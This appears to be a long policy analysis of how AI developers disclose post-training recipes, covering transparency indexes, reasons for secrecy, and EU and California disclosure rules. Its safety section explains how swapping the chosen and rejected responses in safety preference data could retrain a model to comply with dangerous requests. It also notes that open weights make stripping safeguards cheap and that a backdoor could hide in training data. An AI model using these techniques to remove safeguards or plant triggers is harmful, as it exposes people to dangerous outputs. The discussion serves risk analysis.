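For o3, OpenAI scored four of the five points for safety measures and one of the 12 for data acquisition, which closely resembles the imbalance in the gpt-oss card. This suggests that the imbalance reflects how OpenAI documents its models in general and has little to do with whether the weights are open.

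Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26, compared with an average of 41. The five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the other eight, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. IBM scored 95 for Granite 3.3, which is also open-weight. It disclosed that about $2 million of the roughly $10 million it spent on Granite 3 8B went to post-training and the experiments for it.

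Meta got 31 points, only one fewer than DeepSeek, although the R1 papers contain far more about post-training than anything Meta published on Llama 4. The scores are close because the index covers much more than post-training. DeepSeek got the points for training stages and their aims, while Meta got none for stages. But Meta got 80% of the points for safeguards that customers can apply, and DeepSeek got none of those. Both totals are fair measures of a company's general openness, but they are of little use for choosing which of the two recipes to study.

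The scorers also made some questionable decisions. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Qwen3 the point for stages but counts only two in post-training. The scorers seem to have mistaken two aims of the training, control over thinking and distillation into smaller models, for stages, though the report names all four stages under another indicator. The DeepSeek report states under subject areas that there is no further information on how DeepSeek post-trained R1, but under data size it uses the 800,000 SFT examples from the Nature supplement. It also gives DeepSeek no credit for third-party access to its data, though Nature's reviewers received the post-training data. Two scorers can agree closely and still make such errors if both rely on the same notes.

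#### Falling scores on a changing test

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Google's by six.

These falls overstate the change in what companies disclose, because the test changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the index's team made some of the old ones stricter. Scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. In 2025 the companies could respond to their first scores, which gained them nearly ten points on average. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. A real decline is still possible. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both raised their scores on the stricter test, and Mistral's loss of 37 points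 is too large for the missing report alone to explain.

The indicators on training stages and their aims are a better guide to post-training disclosure, because the group they belong to changed little between editions. About half of the companies now disclose this information, fewer than in earlier editions. This decline is consistent with the drop in detail from Llama 3 to Llama 4, and it is the most useful evidence in the index that companies across the industry now describe their post-training in less detail.

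### The European Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index rates models rather than companies, and its team updates it during the year. The version of 27 August 2026 includes gpt-oss, R1, Gemma, Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen and Mistral Large 3. The index groups its checks into availability (weights, data and training code), documentation (code documentation, hardware, preprints, peer-reviewed papers, model cards and datasheets) and access (licences).

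For post-training, its most valuable feature is that it rates the base model and the "end user model" separately, for both data and weights. A developer that published its web text but withheld its SFT examples and preference pairs would get data credit only for the base model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index often combines the two. For example, DeepSeek's point for data size covers both 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text and R1's SFT examples.

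The European index's main list of models doesn't show scores, which are available in a downloadable file. The list is probably in order of openness, because it begins with models whose developers publish a great deal, such as YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo, but the order isn't explained there. If it is by openness, gpt-oss ranks above R1 and Llama 4 ranks above Llama 3.1, both the reverse of the comparison table. Some of these models could be tied, so the order is weak evidence. Still, these rankings wouldn't be surprising, because none of the index's categories covers rewards, training settings or safety steps, the subjects on which Meta wrote much more for Llama 3 than for Llama 4.

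### Where the measures disagree

The measures overlap on only a few models, but even there they give very different pictures.

| Model | Full marks in the comparison table (of 7) | Safeguards mentioned, Casper and colleagues (of 5) | Transparency index (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 (expanded paper) | 0 | 32 |
| Qwen3 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 1 | not covered |
| gpt-oss | 0 | 2 | not covered |
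| Llama 4 | 0 | not covered | 31 |

R1 comes first in one column and last in another. The pattern is reversed for gpt-oss, as OpenAI mentioned more safeguards than any other developer in the survey but has the most "absent" marks in the comparison table. Anyone who cites a single measure to show that a developer is open or secretive should therefore say what it counted. The survey is the best measure of whether a developer thought about people altering its model. The transparency index is better for judging a company's overall conduct, including how it treats its data workers. Neither is much help for repeating a training run.

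All of these counts, including the comparison table, have the same weaknesses. They record whether a developer gave a figure, but not whether the figure is right. The expanded R1 paper gets its full mark for data quantities even though the number of questions it reports doesn't fit the number of passes through them. The counts also treat all items of one kind alike, so DeepSeek's disclosure of its clipping value makes no difference to the marks in the comparison table, even though it was useful to outsiders. Gaps are also harder to identify when a developer explains little. Nobody can fault Meta for withholding the size of Llama 4's reward model, because Meta hasn't said whether there was one.

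Trying to repeat the training avoids some of these problems. It takes far more resources than reading a report, but leaving out a constant can noticeably affect the score, and a team can find out which omissions matter by fixing them one at a time.

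## Why weights are published and recipes are not

Attempts to repeat a training run can show which omissions matter, but not why developers made them. Developers seldom give their reasons. Outsiders usually cite competition, copyright, contracts, safety or cost. A good test of each explanation is whether publishing the missing item would cause the supposed problem. For example, copyright can't explain why a developer withholds a learning rate, because nobody can bring a copyright suit over one.

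### Competition

Releasing weights for free attracts users. Lambert writes that big companies support open models partly to "commoditize their complements". A complement is something people buy along with a product, so if models are free, customers have more to spend on what they need to run them. Alibaba sells cloud computing and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit from models they give away.

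A recipe is useful for longer than any one model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques like those for o3, DeepSeek kept V4's GRPO settings close to its earlier ones, and Mistral reused Magistral's GRPO recipe for Ministral 3. The research firm SemiAnalysis says o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of OpenAI's progress. If so, publishing OpenAI's recipe would have given rivals most of what set those models apart. Data may be the most valuable part of a recipe. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who reviewed over 150 public studies and system reports, call reasoning data "often the key variable" in whether post-training succeeds.

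Developers can also attach conditions to weights. According to Lambert, the licences for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass $20 million in revenue. A published reward design is much harder to control because a rival can write its own version without copying anything.

The clearest statement from a developer is in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The suit challenges California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, partly on trade-secret grounds, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied, which suggests that a company can obey the law without revealing anything sensitive. This weakens xAI's case but not the general argument about competition, because a recipe would reveal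 far more than those companies' short filings.

A published recipe could help a rival train a better model, while copying a published model's answers mostly helps the rival catch up with that model. Even so, the weights already reveal a great deal. Anyone can use R1 to generate answers, and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model learned more from such answers than from its own reinforcement learning.

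Competition also doesn't explain why DeepSeek published most of R1's settings after peer review, or why Mistral published Magistral's reward values, since both companies sell access to their models. DeepSeek still withholds R1's SFT examples, but it apparently lost little by publishing the settings, so other developers may omit theirs more from habit than from strategy.

### Copyright

A developer that publishes its training data makes itself easier to sue. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that anyone can search a public dataset for protected works, whereas it is harder to prove what a secret one contains. They add that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data.

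Meta's first Llama paper, from February 2023, listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the model's training data. That July, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, and their complaint cited the paper. The Llama 2 paper, published less than two weeks later, did not name its datasets. Meta had probably decided to leave them out before the suit, but the suit shows that naming them carried a legal risk. In June 2025 the judge ruled that Meta's copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he said that the writers lost because their arguments were weak, and that such copying would be illegal in many cases.

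Even a well-documented open model can lose its training data. The Pile, the public dataset used to train EleutherAI's Pythia models, drew a takedown request, as a participant notes in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. Using only copyright-free text is also difficult. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* explains that public-domain status varies between countries and that only a minority of public-domain works carry a label that software can read.

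In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Gray said that AI companies were working more with copyright holders. This disclosure would be especially useful to someone deciding whether to sue, but Gray's remarks are not an admission that OpenAI fears supplying evidence.

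Secrecy protects a developer only until a case reaches court, where the other side can demand internal documents. Kadrey and the other authors who sued Meta obtained internal documents about its downloads from LibGen, a pirate library.

Copyright also explains secrecy about pre-training much better than secrecy about post-training. Copyright disputes mostly concern books, news and other text copied in bulk. Some post-training data carries a similar risk, such as the examples Alibaba built from question-and-answer websites and GitHub. But developers commission much of the rest or generate it with their own models. They could also publish the number of examples and the rewards without reproducing any protected text.

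### Contracts, consent and other companies' models

Developers don't have the right to publish some of the data they use. DeepSeek says on a disclosure page quoted by Stanford CRFM that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. Zingg and colleagues write that owners of proprietary data are unlikely to agree to its publication, and that publishing human-annotated data can also raise ethical problems. A developer that promised to use only publishable data might therefore have to accept a weaker model.

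Publishing training data based on user conversations raises the question of consent. In its V4 model card, DeepSeek writes that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for what it calls optimization training, and that a small part may be based on user input. It says it encrypts this input and removes identifying details. People who agreed to let a company train on their conversations have not necessarily agreed to let everyone read them. Even with names removed, someone may be recognisable from the details of a medical or legal question.

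These are good reasons to withhold particular examples, but not to withhold everything about them. DeepSeek, for instance, gave the number of R1's preference pairs without publishing the pairs. Developers can also release what they are free to share, as Nvidia does.

Data generated by another company's model raises a different problem. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had broken this rule, and DeepSeek later denied deliberately using OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pre-training. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation from Claude. A developer that had broken such terms would have a strong reason to hide its SFT data, because the other company could search that data for its own model's wording.

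But the lack of a public dataset is poor evidence of a violation. Meta says it generated much of Llama 3's SFT data with its own models, and it didn't publish that data either. Such terms don't always prevent publication, either. Ai2 released Tülu 3's training data even though GPT-4o had written many of the responses. Developers can also avoid the problem by using a model with a permissive licence. R1's MIT licence allows distillation, so Open-R1 could share its collection of R1's solutions.

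### Safety

Could publishing safety data help people remove a model's safeguards? Preference data shows how it might. Suppose each pair has a dangerous request, a refusal $y_c$ as the chosen response and a harmful answer $y_r$ as the rejected one. An attacker who swaps the two responses gets the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log q(y_r) - \log q(y_c)]\big)$$

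where $q$ is again the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Training now makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less so. The file that taught the model to refuse can therefore teach it to comply, with no new writing or labelling.

This would save an attacker some work, but probably not much. Zingg and colleagues find that open weights already let attackers remove safety training cheaply, and that weights help attackers more than data or code do. A developer could also publish the prompts and refusals but withhold the harmful answers. Tülu 3 is somewhat reassuring about publication, because its training data is public and the 405B model still did about as well as Meta's version on safety tests. But those tests cover the unaltered models and don't measure how easily someone could retrain them.

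People who want to keep a model safe would gain more from the data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, helped write the framework. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could mix the original safety examples back in if it had them. Without them, it has to write its own and guess the developer's policy.

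The best argument for secrecy is that developers can't recall released weights. If an outsider finds a gap in the safety data, the fix may require retraining, and Tse and colleagues note that it works only if users choose to install it. Attackers can keep the old weights, so they may be able to exploit a publicly disclosed gap permanently.

Zingg and colleagues also think that full transparency does less for trust than people expect. Users can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data, since running the same training twice gives different weights and few organisations could afford to repeat it. A dishonest developer could also hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, in a handful of documents that nobody would notice among trillions of tokens. A possible solution is to train on secure hardware that certifies what was run. So far this works only for small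 models and for fine-tuning, so developers may be able to certify parts of post-training before they can certify pre-training.

This is a reason not to trust a model just because its data is public, but it isn't a reason against publishing. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team could learn from DeepSeek's method without reproducing its exact weights. Safety is a plausible reason to withhold harmful answers or a list of hazardous texts, but a very weak reason to withhold how a developer rewards correct mathematics.

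### Cost

Releasing a recipe takes more work than uploading weights. Training code may depend on the developer's own machines and internal software, and an environment for training agents may contain websites or programs the developer has no right to distribute. The developer also has to remove passwords, write instructions and answer questions when the code fails on other machines.

Developers may also have paid heavily for the parts that are hardest to replace. Feuer writes that other new labs have bought closed datasets and hired large engineering teams to build private reinforcement learning systems, and that they sometimes release weaker versions of these systems as open source. These releases can help outsiders but may mislead them if they assume the same software trained the model.

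Marin avoids some of the work of preparing records for release because it works in public from the start, so the records already exist when the model is ready. For a company that has worked privately, preparing them afterwards could take months. But that work can't explain why reports omit individual numbers. Meta could have added Llama 3's batch size in a few words, and DeepSeek could have included R1's clipping value in the first preprint.

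### What developers have said and what others infer

Most of the evidence on motives is indirect. The table separates what developers have said or done from the conclusions that others draw.

| Reason | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | xAI's trade-secret claim in court | Developers withhold recipes to protect their next models |
| Copyright | OpenAI's opposition to telling copyright holders what is in its data | Developers keep datasets secret to avoid supplying evidence |
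| Contracts and consent | DeepSeek's use of licensed data and user input | The agreements forbid publication |
| Other companies' models | Accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek's partial denial | Developers hide SFT data because it contains forbidden outputs |
| Safety | Warnings from OpenAI and Z.AI about altered weights | Publishing safety data would add much to the danger |
| Cost | Marin's account of building its own system | Large developers find a full release too expensive |

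None of the six developers covered earlier appears to have said publicly that it withholds its post-training recipe to stay ahead of competitors. Competition is still the most convincing general explanation, because it is the only one that applies to data, rewards, code and settings. The other reasons mostly concern data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that releasing weights and code but not data may be the best choice for some uses. This would avoid most of the copyright and consent problems, yet few large developers publish their training code, which suggests that competition and cost matter more to them than the law does.

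### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover every stage "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning".

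Several questions in the template concern post-training data directly:

- Did the provider train on conversations with its models, or on data from its other services?
- Did it use synthetic data, including feedback from an AI model during reinforcement learning, and which models on the market produced it?
- Did it use other sources, such as labels from people it hired?

A full answer to the second question could identify a teacher model like the one Google leaves unnamed for Gemma 3. If the teacher isn't on the market, the provider has to give information about it but doesn't necessarily have to name it.

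The template asks for much less detail about quantities. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The range covers all training stages combined. For a model like R1, the total would be more than 14.8 trillion tokens, so the provider would tick the top box with or without the 4.3 billion tokens of SFT data.

The rule for public datasets has a similar effect. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all public data of that type. If half of those 14.8 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the threshold would be 222 billion tokens, about 50 times the size of R1's SFT set. A provider could therefore describe a public collection of instructions or mathematics problems in general terms without naming it.

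A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as the provider of a new one reports only the data it added. Its summary would be almost entirely about post-training, so it could be more informative than the original developer's. But the template doesn't cover rewards, settings or code. The Commission set this limit deliberately. It says it wanted to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", and so accepts the competition argument for most of what a recipe contains.

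The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Of the nine models in the comparison table, only gpt-oss came out after the first date, on 5 August 2025. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin lists gpt-oss among 46 models that it thinks need a summary and for which it has found none. The page also lists 80 summaries that the lab did find. The count of missing summaries is probably too low, since the page lists no Qwen models, though Alibaba released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 in 2026.

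Providers were slow to publish summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for the latest models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral, and Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found none from any major provider more than six months after the template came out. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

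The lab grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. These are its grades for some open-weight models:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus v1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (Nvidia) | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | C+ | C |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The order roughly matches how much these developers publish voluntarily. The grades also depend on factors such as how easy the document is to find, so the scores for separate parts are more useful here. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary for Muse Glimmer's teacher model 86% for transparency about user data but only 16% for synthetic and other data, the part that covers much of post-training. AI Accountability Lab scored Google's summary for Gemma 4 at 45% for user data and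 78% for synthetic and other data.

Meta's answer shows why its score is low. The template asks for the names of the models that produced the synthetic data, but Meta (2026) writes that "a collection of generative AI models" produced material such as ideal responses and "golden training datasets". This confirms that models wrote some of the examples Muse Spark learned from, but doesn't identify them, so readers can't tell whether Meta used another company's model.

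### California's AB 2013 and two filings

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems, free or paid, that were released since 2022 and are available to Californians. Section 3111 of the Civil Code lists twelve items that a developer must publish about its data, including the sources or owners, the number of data points (a range is enough), the types of labels, any purchases or licences, and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts some security, aviation and national defence systems, but has no exemption for open weights.

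The law covers post-training because it defines training to include fine-tuning (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). A company that substantially modifies someone else's model also counts as a developer, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). But the law requires only a "high-level summary", and none of the twelve items concerns rewards, algorithms or settings.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all of the company's systems together. It lists the sources as public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from users and "human trainers and researchers". The last group presumably includes the people who write example responses and rank answers. The only quantity given is "trillions of tokens". OpenAI doesn't name gpt-oss or any other model, or say which data was used at which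 stage of training. It refers readers to its system cards for more information, and the gpt-oss card has two sentences on post-training data.

Meta's page on its training data is longer and follows the law's list closely. It covers Meta's openly available models as well as its products. Meta says that most of its data is unlabelled but that some labels record "human ratings". It also says that it buys or licenses some datasets and uses synthetic data where real data is scarce. It gives no proportions and doesn't separate pre-training from post-training.

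OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings may set the standard for other developers. Goodwin (2026) reports that many appeared to be waiting for these first examples and would probably base their own on them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the two filings keep to broad descriptions and leave out details that companies consider competitively sensitive. Meta disclosed far more about human preference data voluntarily, in its Llama 3 paper, than it did on its page for California.
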